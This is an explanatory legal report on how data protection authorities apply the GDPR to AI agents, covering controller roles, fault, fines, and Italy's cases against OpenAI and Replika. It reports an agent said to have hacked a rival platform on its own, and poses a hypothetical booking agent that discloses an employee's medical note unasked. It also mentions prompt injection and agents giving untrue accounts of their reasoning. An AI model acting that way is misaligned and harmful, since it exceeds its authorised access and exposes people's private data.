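# Data protection authorities and the failures of AI agents

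## How data protection law applies to an AI agent

Data protection authorities are the public regulators that enforce privacy law. In 2026 several of them turned their attention to AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf as well as answering questions. On 22 July 2026 *The Times* reported that an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had hacked a rival platform by itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the story as an example of behaviour that would be criminal in a human. Regulators cannot fine a program, so the question is which of them, if any, can act against the organisations behind it.

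An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and uses tools to take actions, such as reading email or running code, with limited human direction. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, treat the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. For example, an agent that writes a bad email may also send it, whereas a chatbot only produces the text. The human sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to pursue it and can change its approach along the way.

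A data protection authority is an independent public body that can investigate and issue fines. Ireland has the Data Protection Commission (DPC), Spain the AEPD, Italy the Garante, the Netherlands the AP, France the CNIL and the United Kingdom the ICO. The EU authorities enforce the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) (2016), which has applied since 2018. The UK has its own version.

The GDPR has no rule about agents, but it applies to any technology that handles information about people. The EU's AI Act contains no legal definition of an agent, as Nannini and colleagues point out. In early 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, had published no guidance specifically on agents either. To use the GDPR, a data protection authority has to establish that the agent's actions involved personal data, that they amounted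 to processing, which organisation was responsible, and which duty that organisation broke. If any of these is missing, the case belongs to the police, a civil court or another regulator, or to nobody.

### Personal data and processing

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers. Most AI agents doing office work will encounter personal data within seconds of starting, in a calendar entry or the sender line of an email.

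Some AI agents never process personal data, so data protection law does not apply to them. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) mentions a team of agents that looks for anomalies in stock market data, and excludes such systems from its guidance. An agent that wipes a company's engineering drawings may do far more damage than one that leaks a phone number, but a data protection authority can act only on the leak.

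Tests are a less obvious case, because developers often use invented data. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras* (2023) dealt with a Lithuanian COVID-19 app whose IT testing used fictitious data, except for the phone numbers of one company's employees. The judges held that the purpose of an operation does not affect whether it counts as processing, so testing is not exempt. The law excludes properly anonymous data and data about people who do not exist, but covers data that someone could link back to a person with additional information. It therefore still applies when an agent reaches real people's records during a test.

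This boundary could move. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed a negotiating position on changes to EU data and privacy rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun, and the current law applies until they produce a new one.

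Processing is an even wider term, which Article 4 defines as any operation on personal data, including retrieval, consultation, disclosure by transmission and erasure. An agent that opens an email only to check whether it is relevant has already processed the personal data in it. The AEPD also warns that each call to an outside tool is in effect a partial output. Data can therefore leave the organisation in the middle of a task, in a message that neither the user nor the company sees.

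Article 2 of the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so a person who lets an agent sort family photographs does not have to carry out an impact assessment. The exemption does not extend to the company that supplies the service. Article 2 also excludes police work, which falls under separate rules. Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to companies outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

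### Who answers for the agent

The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it carries most of the duties. A processor handles the data for the controller and follows its instructions. Software can't be either, because Article 4 reserves both roles for natural or legal persons, public authorities, agencies and other bodies. According to *ICO tech futures report agentic AI key takeaways for organisations*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, the British regulator (the ICO) likewise holds that agents have no legal personality, however autonomous they are. The ICO itself wrote in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate".

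Reed and colleagues argue that a company is responsible for deciding how data is processed even if its agent chose to send a file and nobody at the company knew it would. In their view, choosing to use such an agent is itself a decision about the purposes and means of processing, and whatever the agent then does cannot be separated from that decision. They cite the Dutch tax authority, which tried the opposite argument after its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority said that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument. The scoring system was not an agent in the sense used here, but a company that blamed its agent would be making much the same argument.

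The AEPD cuts through what it calls "technological fog" by imagining a person in the agent's place. Its example is an agent that spots a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks exchange rates and transport, and buys the tickets. An office assistant or a contracted travel agency used to do that work, and the legal analysis of purpose, necessity and access is the same in each case. If the company runs the agent itself, the agent resembles the assistant and the company is responsible for it. If another firm provides the agent as a service, that firm resembles the travel agency and is normally a processor.

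The method also classifies the services an agent contacts during a task. A website that supplies opening hours and cannot link the request to anyone has no data protection role. A translation or language-model service that receives personal data to complete the task is a processor. An insurer that receives a patient's bill from a hospital's agent is a controller in its own right, as it would be if a clerk had sent the bill.

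An AI agent is harder to supervise than an employee. An employer can question a clerk about a mistake and expect to learn something. Reed and colleagues note that an agent imitates causal reasoning and may confuse a correlation with a cause, and that it can give a plausible account of its own reasons that need not be true. This difficulty does not let the company shift responsibility to the software.

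### Developer, deploying company and user

Responsibility stays with people and organisations, and a typical agent involves several: the developer that trained the underlying model, sometimes a second firm that built the agent around it, the company that uses the agent, and the user who types the request. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge and control are divided among them. Developers know the weaknesses of their models but not what customers will do with them. The businesses using the agent know what they want it for but may never hear about the weaknesses, partly because suppliers keep them confidential. A failure can also come from two components that each worked as intended.

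European case law gives an authority fairly wide room to treat an organisation as a controller. In the Lithuanian case, a public health centre had commissioned the COVID-19 app from a small company, ITSS. The regulator fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000. The centre said ITSS was the sole controller, and ITSS said it was only a processor working on the centre's instructions. The Court of Justice of the EU asked who had actually influenced the purposes and means of the processing for their own ends. The centre could be a controller even though it had processed no data itself, signed no contract and never acquired the app, because it had wanted the app and helped decide which questions it asked. It would have avoided responsibility for the resulting processing only if it had expressly objected before the app's release. A business that pilots an AI agent without a contract could likewise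 still be a controller.

The same judgment allows for joint controllers, meaning two or more organisations that together determine the purposes and means. They can qualify without a formal arrangement, and even if one of them has no access to the data. Their decisions must complement each other, and each must have a tangible effect on the processing. Joint controllers are not necessarily equally responsible, so an authority has to look at the stage and degree of each party's involvement.

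The law firm Bristows expects regulators to apply joint controllership to agents, as they did in online advertising, and notes that this would let everyone avoid the underlying question. Bristows thinks authorities and courts tend to hold responsible the party best able to protect people. That will often be the developer, because a developer can fix the product for every customer at once.

Bristows also identifies a legal obstacle to that instinct. The GDPR regulates the processing of data, not the making of tools. Where a company runs an agent wholly on its own machines, the AEPD sees no further question of responsibility, so the company alone bears the duties even if a design flaw caused the failure. The GDPR covers the developer when it hosts the service, and more clearly when it uses customers' data for its own purposes, such as training the next model. The user is usually an employee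 acting for the company, which is then responsible for the employee's use as well.

Reed and colleagues think this is unfair to the deploying company, since it bears the risk of faults it could neither see nor correct. They want regulation to cover the rest of the supply chain while keeping the deploying company as the main responsible party. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded their project. Under present law, the deploying company is the safest target for an authority because it chose the agent, gave it access and benefits from its work, and the authority can prove this without analysing the model's inner workings.

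### The duties

To bring a case, the authority has to name the provision that the controller or processor infringed; an unwelcome result is not enough. Six articles are the most relevant to agents.

| Article | Duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Principles, including lawfulness, a defined purpose, no more data than necessary, accuracy, limited storage and security | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
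| 22 | Limits on decisions taken solely by automated means | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| 24 | General responsibility to put suitable measures in place and be able to demonstrate compliance | None of its own |
| 25 | Data protection by design and by default | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| 32 | Security appropriate to the risk | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| 35 | Impact assessment before high-risk processing | €10 million or 2% of turnover |

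Of the Article 5 principles, AI agents put the most strain on purpose and necessity. The ICO lists as a new risk that organisations will define an agent's purpose too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. An agent with a vague purpose and broad access to accounts will tend to collect any data that might help. The AEPD gives the example of a company that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the list, which processes every guest's data, or ask the organiser about that one name. A human assistant could also download the whole list, and in both cases the outcome depends on the instructions and the design.

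Article 5(2) adds accountability, which means the controller must be able to demonstrate that it followed the principles. In practice this favours the authority. An agent given the same input can take different sequences of actions on different days, so a company that kept no logs will struggle to show what happened, let alone that it was lawful. Article 24 turns accountability into a general duty to adopt suitable measures. It is in neither of the GDPR's lists of finable provisions, so a fine has to be based on a related provision.

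Article 25 requires data protection in the system's design and default settings. Reed and colleagues conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards cannot satisfy it, and that the controller must use technical means to restrict what the agent can process. This is probably the most demanding reading of any duty in the table, and the closest to prescribing how engineers should build the system. Article 32, on security, overlaps with Article 25. It covers familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, and is also relevant to prompt injection, where someone places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction.

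Article 35 requires the controller to finish an impact assessment, a written analysis of risks to people, before high-risk processing begins. Bristows asks how anyone can do this when the agent will only work out the details later. The firm answers that a company may have to forbid whatever it has not assessed, in which case the assessment would limit what the agent may do as well as record the risks.

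Article 22 applies to fewer agents. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless that person explicitly consents, a contract with them makes the decision necessary, or the law authorises it. People can challenge such a decision and ask for a human to review it. Nannini and colleagues point to recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft the rejections. The UK has loosened its version, which now prohibits only decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, though people can still challenge the others. Bristows observes that job applicants routinely volunteer such data, so the UK prohibition may cover more decisions than it first appears to.

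### Powers and fines

Article 58 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets an authority audit a controller or processor, order it to hand over information, and obtain access to the personal data it holds. The authority can also enter premises and examine equipment, though national procedure may require a judge's permission first. In a case about an agent, the useful evidence will probably be the instructions the company wrote, the list of the agent's tools and permissions, and the record of what it did. Where a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main establishment normally leads the case.

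The corrective powers range from mild to severe. An authority can warn that planned processing is likely to break the law, issue a reprimand, or order changes in a specified manner and by a specified date. It can also limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. A ban could matter more to an agent's maker than any fine, because an agent barred from reading email, for example, would lose much of its use.

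An authority can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them. Article 83 sets a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of the undertaking's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Articles 25 to 39, which include the duties on design, security and impact assessment. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles or people's rights, and for disobeying an authority's order. In both cases, the percentage gives the higher maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a group with a turnover of €10 billion faces maximums of €200 million and €400 million.

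One security failure can infringe both the security principle in Article 5 and the security duty in Article 32. When linked operations infringe several provisions, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious infringement.

These are maximum fines, and the amount in each case depends on many factors, including how many people the infringement affected, what kind of data it exposed, whether the organisation had taken technical precautions, whether it reported the problem itself, and what it gained. An authority may also decide not to impose a fine. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this discretion and its limits in *Case C-768/21* (2024).

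### Intent or negligence

An authority must also prove fault before it can fine anyone. The Court of Justice of the EU set this rule in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). The Berlin authority had found tenants' documents in a filing system that, the company said, did not allow it to erase them. In 2019 it fined Deutsche Wohnen, a property group with some 163,000 homes, about €14.4 million. A Berlin court threw the decision out because German law allowed a fine on a company only for an offence by an identified person in a leading position.

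The Court of Justice of the EU has held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if management neither took part nor knew. The authority does not have to identify the individual. This matters a good deal for AI agents, because there may be no single person whose mistake explains the event.

But the court held that any fine under Article 83 requires a culpable infringement. It rejected the argument by Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council that member states could allow fines without proof of intent or negligence. The threshold is not very high, since a controller is at fault if it "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR.

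When an agent misfires, whether the company could have foreseen the failure may depend on what counts as the conduct. If it is the particular act, such as sending one file, the company will often have a decent argument that nobody could have foreseen it. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. If the conduct is the decision to connect an untested agent to every mailbox in the firm, foresight is much easier to show. The second reading fits the Deutsche Wohnen judgment better, because the court examined the controller's own conduct. It also fits how authorities already write about agents. After the ICO and AEPD publications of January and February 2026, a company will have trouble claiming that excessive access was an unknown danger. However, no ruling of the EU court in this line of cases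 has yet involved an agent, and a good defence lawyer would argue for the first reading.

Reed and colleagues also see a perverse incentive not to monitor agents closely, since monitoring creates evidence of what a company knew, while a company that barely looks can plead ignorance. The concern is real, but the plea is weaker than it sounds. The test covers what the controller could not have been unaware of, and the accountability principle requires the controller to demonstrate compliance. A company that chose not to know what its agent was doing also looks a lot like a negligent one.

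The Court of Justice of the EU held in the Lithuanian ruling that a controller can also be fined for its processor's acts. The controller escapes the fine if the processor pursued its own purposes, handled the data in a way incompatible with the agreed arrangements, or acted in a way nobody could reasonably think the controller had agreed to. Companies that rent an agent from a supplier will surely invoke these exceptions when the agent does something strange. The argument should succeed if the supplier changed the service without the customer's knowledge. It seems much less likely to succeed if the customer chose the agent because it would work out for itself how to reach a goal.

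The fault requirement applies to fines. An authority can still order a company to change an agent or switch it off, even if the company was careful.

### A medical note sent to a hotel

The travel agent in the AEPD's example could make the following mistake. A company lets the agent book staff trips and gives it access to calendars and mailboxes. An employee is due in Lyon for two nights. While looking for the dates, the agent finds a doctor's note about the employee's recent back operation, infers that a ground-floor room would help, and attaches the note to the booking request without being asked.

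The note is personal data about health. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or necessity under employment law. A person who agrees to have a trip booked has not explicitly consented to the hotel seeing their medical history. The agent processed the data when it retrieved the note, consulted it and disclosed it by transmission. Any good intentions the agent may have had are irrelevant.

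The employer is the controller because it wanted the trips booked and chose the agent to do it. If a software firm hosts the agent, that firm is a processor, like the travel agency, and a model developer whose service the agent calls is probably a sub-processor. Either would become a controller if it kept the note to train its own models. The hotel is a separate controller because it keeps guest records for its own purposes, and it now holds a document it never requested. The employee, who is both the user and the victim, has no data protection duties here.

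Article 5 is central to the case. The hotel needed only a name, two dates and perhaps the words "ground floor", so the note disclosed more than was necessary, and it was sent outside the company without proper confidentiality. Under Article 25, the question is why the booking tool was designed so that it could open medical correspondence at all and attach files to outgoing messages without approval. The same facts also raise a security issue under Article 32. An impact assessment may well have been compulsory if the agent reads every employee's mail, but this is less clear if it sees only a calendar. Article 22 does not apply, since reserving a room is hardly a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The disclosure may also be a personal data breach, which would trigger a separate duty to notify, with its own deadlines.

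The authority could now demand the logs and the agent's permissions, then order the company to disconnect the mailbox or ban the agent from reading it until the company has fixed the fault. If the company's group turns over €300 million a year, the maximum fine for the Article 5 and Article 9 breaches is €20 million. Any fine should be far lower, because the case involves only one note and one hotel. A reprimand and an order to change the settings would be more likely, particularly if the company admitted the fault quickly and got the hotel to delete the file.

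Whether the company can be fined at all, even a small amount, depends on what it did beforehand. If it connected the whole mailbox because that was the default, ran no tests, and ignored a warning in the supplier's manual, an authority could easily find it negligent. But if the company had limited the agent to calendars, tested it, and required approval for attachments, and the supplier then removed those limits in an update without telling anyone, the company would have a serious defence against a fine. The employee would have suffered the same disclosure, but the authority would do better to start with the supplier.

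## Italy's ban and fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT

Italy's case against OpenAI began with an emergency ban, led to a fine, and then went to court on appeal. It concerned ChatGPT in its first months, when the product was a chatbot, not an agent. But the developer of an agent would face much the same questions about which duty it broke, whether it was at fault, and which country's regulator could act against it.

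### The leak and the ban

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in place of their own. OpenAI confirmed that they might also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards belonging to subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version.

The Garante closed its investigation with its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which attributes the leak to a few faulty lines of code, not an attack on OpenAI. The code duplicated some exchanges and delivered them to the wrong users over nine hours. The leak affected 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active at the time, including up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the fault the same day.

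OpenAI reported the leak to Ireland's DPC on 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. The company was about to open an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the DPC would share the report with the other authorities. It sent nothing to the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press.

On 30 March, ten days after the leak, the Garante's president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't answer users without processing their data, so the order amounted to a ban on the service.

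The Garante's main reasons for the ban, rather than the leak, were concerns that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and produced false statements about real people. It also objected that nothing stopped children under 13 from using a service whose terms excluded them. These problems dated from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, but came to the regulator's attention through a bug that OpenAI had already fixed. Similarly, one email misdirected by an agent may be enough to start an investigation of its maker, and the authority can then examine the whole product.

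### What OpenAI changed to return

OpenAI met the Garante's leadership and sent a letter of commitments. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban subject to nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models and link to it where people would see it before signing up. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training and correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to ask users their age and stop citing its contract with them as the legal basis for training. OpenAI could instead rely on consent or on "legitimate interest", which allows an organisation to process data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights.

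The other two conditions required OpenAI to present a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven. It had chosen legitimate interest, rewritten its privacy information and added an objection and deletion form for European users. The service now required new users to enter a date of birth and turned away anyone who gave an age under 13. Correction was the weakest part, because OpenAI was still researching how to do it. OpenAI later said that if it could not correct a model's false statement about someone, it would block that person's details from ChatGPT's answers. The Garante let the service return, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a news item by the privacy professionals' association IAPP that cites Reuters.

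The date-of-birth question relied on children telling the truth. In September 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it had hired Yoti, an outside company, to verify ages from an identity document or estimate them from a selfie. Yoti would tell OpenAI only the result.

For the information campaign, OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought advertising space in two national papers, put up a web page and offered to make a video with the Garante. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it first, as the order required. When OpenAI offered television and radio messages as well, the Garante replied that these plans fell below its expectations.

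### The fine

The fine took much longer than the ban. The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024, held a hearing in April and adopted its decision on 2 November. It announced the €15 million fine on 20 December, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million.

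| What the Garante found | GDPR articles | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the leak | 33 | €320,000 |
| OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training before launch | 5(2) and 6 | Part of a joint €9 million |
| OpenAI did not properly inform users and non-users | 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Part of a joint €9 million |
| OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages | 24 and 25(1) | Part of a joint €9 million |
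| OpenAI did not carry out the information campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | €5.68 million |

More than a third of the total fine was therefore for disobeying an order, and only about 2% was for the handling of the leak. OpenAI had reported the leak on time, but to the wrong regulator. It had no EU establishment at the time, so the Garante held that it should have notified the authority of every country with affected users. The Garante treated this as a minor infringement because few Italians were affected, the data were not especially sensitive, and OpenAI had acted quickly.

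In its reasoning, the regulator did not find that OpenAI's security was inadequate. Its formal order lists Article 32, the security duty, but omits Article 33, the duty to report breaches, so the reference to Article 32 looks like a mistake. If so, the regulator did not fine OpenAI for the bug itself. An agent's developer might likewise avoid a fine for a fault it fixed within hours, but still be fined for failing to report it.

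The Garante held that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal basis for training on people's data before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's first draft assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch, and a second document was undated. Under the accountability principle, this was enough for an infringement even if the training itself turned out to be lawful, which the Garante did not decide.

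The findings on transparency were more damaging. The privacy policy existed only in English, and users could not read it before entering their data. It mentioned "improving" services without explaining that this included training AI models on conversations. People who did not use ChatGPT received no notice, although OpenAI had trained its models on information about them from the web. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 articles, research papers and notices it had published since 2016, but the Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have looked for them.

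OpenAI also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. The Garante pointed to OpenAI's own terms, which required parental permission for users aged 13 to 18. OpenAI relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for providing the service, so without any check it could not show that its contracts with teenagers were valid. The Garante dropped a separate charge about children's consent because OpenAI was not relying on consent.

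OpenAI's broadest defence was that it had not been at fault. It cited the *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment, under which an authority must establish intent or negligence, and said it had released ChatGPT as a research preview without expecting so many users. The Garante replied that the GDPR applies before a product becomes popular. It found OpenAI seriously negligent for launching a worldwide service without minimum safeguards.

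The Garante therefore held that OpenAI's negligence lay in its decision to release ChatGPT. An authority could take the same approach to an AI agent, although the court that heard OpenAI's appeal never reviewed the Garante's approach.

In addition to the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI had to submit the plan for approval and explain to the public how to object to the use of their data or have it deleted. The company could have settled the fine by paying half of it within 60 days, but it appealed.

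### How the appeal ended

Filing the appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. Newman (2026) reported the outcome that evening in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, for the legal news service MLex. The Garante has temporarily removed the text of its decision because of the judgment, according to a notice on the decision's page.

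The Tribunale di Roma (2026) upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that Italy was no longer the competent authority, and decided the case on that ground alone. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had infringed the GDPR or whether the fine was too high.

Italy could act alone in 2023 because OpenAI, a California company, had no establishment in the EU. Under the EU's one-stop shop, a company with an establishment there deals mainly with one lead authority. National authorities can each act separately, within their own territory, against a company that has none. OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, but the DPC formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, and Ireland then became the lead authority. The Garante had already brought its charges by then, but it did not issue its decision until almost nine months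 later.

The Garante had tried to solve the problem by dividing the case. It kept the infringements it considered complete before February 2024, such as the missing notification. It sent Ireland the continuing issues, including ChatGPT's false statements about people and whether legitimate interest could justify training.

Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which the national authorities coordinate. Under this opinion, when a company creates its first EU establishment during a case, the case moves to the authority there unless another authority has already made a final decision. The opinion describes the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the Garante concluded that it could keep jurisdiction over infringements that had ended. The judge took "mainly" to mean only that the issue is most common with continuing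 infringements.

The judge also objected that the Garante's approach would leave companies unsure which regulator was in charge, because people can disagree about whether an infringement is finished. A court would even have to examine the merits of a case to determine which regulator was entitled to decide it. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland. The judge held that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully but should have transferred them in February 2024.

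The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is fair with respect to the fine, but the court did not find that OpenAI had complied with the law.

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) say they think the judge got the central question wrong. They believe that which authority can act should depend on whether the infringement had ended. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that was over before OpenAI had any establishment there, and they say the court never explained how it could. If they are right, no authority can now fine OpenAI for that conduct, and a company facing fines in several countries could escape them all by opening an EU office just before the decisions came out. They say the Chinese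 AI company DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could benefit.

Their argument exposes a real weakness in the judgment, but the gap may not exist. The EDPB assumes in its opinion that the new lead authority can continue the case it receives, and nobody has tested whether that includes infringements that have already ended. The judgment also comes from a single judge at first instance, and courts in other countries are free to disagree. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice of the EU may have to settle the matter.

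The Garante might still challenge the ruling. It said in March that it could not decide whether to do so without the court's reasons, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The reasons became public on 28 May, the trade publication PPC Land reported in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

### Whether the ban was worth it

The Garante stopped ChatGPT in Italy ten days after the leak and got most of the changes it wanted within another month. It fined OpenAI 19 months after the ban, but OpenAI never had to pay, and the court annulled the fine two days short of three years after the leak.

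The commentary from Cross-Border Data Forum defends the ban, crediting it with rapid, concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Its author believes that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. The author had doubted the size of the fine, however, which was not far below the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company known for mass facial recognition.

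OpenAI told the Garante that in February 2023, before the ban, users could already opt out of training through an online form. But it admitted that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. Some of the new tools were available across Europe, so the Italian order also improved the service for people in other countries.

OpenAI disputed much of the case for intervening. It said it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their data rights between the launch and March 2023, and inferred that users had suffered no harm. That inference is weak, because people who do not know a company is using their data are unlikely to complain. OpenAI's argument about its limited resources is stronger, because it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and had to answer many authorities at once. Even so, its representatives told the April 2024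 hearing that the Garante's instructions had helped the company improve data protection in its models.

The ban worked partly because OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and could make the changes quickly. The Garante's later order against DeepSeek kept that company out of the market but did not lead it to cooperate in the same way. Some agent failures would also be harder to fix in a month than a missing privacy notice. If an agent discloses files because of how its underlying model behaves, its developer may have no reliable fix, and the authority would have to choose between a long ban and a partial solution.

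Authorities outside Ireland can still act quickly against a company established there, but with narrower powers than Italy had in 2023. The Tribunale di Roma noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets any authority concerned take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people. These measures can last at most three months. An authority can also act when the lead authority declines to, or when a matter substantially affects people only in its own country, which would rarely be true of an agent sold throughout Europe. The Garante could therefore probably still suspend a dangerous agent from a company established in Ireland, but the Irish authority would normally decide on any fine.

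Other large fines have also failed in court. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the court largely accepted the infringements but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. In September, however, imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reported that three rulings by Italy's highest court had strengthened the Garante and should reduce unjustified appeals. Those rulings concerned procedural time limits, so they help little in a dispute over which country's regulator has jurisdiction.

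### The Replika case

The Garante had used the same approach a few weeks before the ChatGPT ban with Replika, a chatbot from the American company Luka that lets users create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. It blocked Replika in February 2023 because of the risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). In April 2025, it decided to fine Luka €5 million.

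The grounds were similar to those in OpenAI's case. In *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May, the Garante announced that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its data processing by the date of the block, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also claimed to exclude minors but had no way of checking users' ages. Its case involved no leak to report and no failed information campaign, the two separate items in OpenAI's fine.

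The Replika case also shows that a ban can leave problems unfixed. Luka had introduced age checks by the time of the fine, but the Garante still found several defects in them. It ordered the company to comply with the GDPR and opened a second investigation, into how Luka trained the model behind the chatbot.

Luka appealed, and the Garante said it would not apply the additional penalty of publishing the decision while the appeal was pending. The EDPB's notice of the decision lists it as a national case, meaning Italy was not acting under another country's lead. The argument that won OpenAI's appeal would help Luka only if Luka had acquired an establishment elsewhere in the EU before the Garante decided. Otherwise a court would have to consider whether launching a chatbot without a legal basis, a proper privacy notice or age checks justifies a fine of millions of euros, a question the Rome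 judge never reached.

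## Clearview AI and DeepSeek: reaching companies outside Europe

OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy, so it negotiated with the Garante, changed ChatGPT and fought its fine in court. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells facial recognition to police forces, ignored most of its European fines. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a popular chatbot, told the Garante that European law did not apply to it. Neither case concerned an agent, but an agent developer with no office in Europe could respond in either way.

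A regulator acting against a company outside Europe first has to show that the GDPR applies, then find a way to make the company pay or obey. Regulators have mostly succeeded in showing that the law covers Clearview, but they have not collected any money from it.

### When the GDPR applies abroad

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers any processing in the context of the activities of an EU establishment, even if the servers are outside the EU. An establishment can be a subsidiary, a branch or a small office, as long as it is a stable arrangement through which the company does real business.

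The office does not have to handle the data itself. In the *Google Spain* judgment of 2014, the Court of Justice of the EU applied the directive that preceded the GDPR to Google's search engine, although Google's Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. The advertising made the search engine profitable, so the court treated the two activities as inseparable. An agent's developer with a sales office in Madrid would therefore have trouble avoiding the GDPR by arguing that the agent runs in California.

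Article 3 also covers a company with no EU establishment if its processing relates to offering goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU, whether or not they are citizens or residents. The company must intend to serve them, and having a website they can open is not enough to show this. The GDPR's introductory text lists signs of intent, such as using a European language or currency or referring to European customers. A company that prices its agent in euros is probably covered. If a company serves only Americans, a customer using its agent on holiday in Rome probably doesn't bring it under the GDPR.

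The other basis for reaching a company with no EU establishment is that its processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour within the EU. This does not require the company to have European customers, so it is the main basis for the cases against Clearview. It is harder to apply to an agent that enters a European organisation's systems during a test, since the developer has offered nothing there and may not have meant to observe anyone.

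Article 3 also covers places outside the EU where a member state's law applies under international law, such as embassies. The UK's version of the GDPR uses the same offering and monitoring tests, but for people in the UK.

### The duty to appoint a representative

Article 27 of the GDPR normally requires a company to appoint a representative in the EU if the regulation covers it only because it offers services to people there or monitors them. The company must make the appointment in writing, and the representative must be in a member state where some of those people are. Public bodies are exempt, as are companies whose processing is occasional, involves no large-scale use of sensitive data and is unlikely to put people at risk. A company whose agent reads customers' mailboxes every day would not be exempt, because that processing is not occasional.

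The representative deals with letters from regulators and members of the public and keeps a record of the company's processing. In its guidelines on territorial scope, the EDPB says that a representative is not an establishment, so appointing one does not give the company a single lead authority. The EDPB also says that the representative is not liable in the company's place, so a regulator cannot collect the company's fine from the representative.

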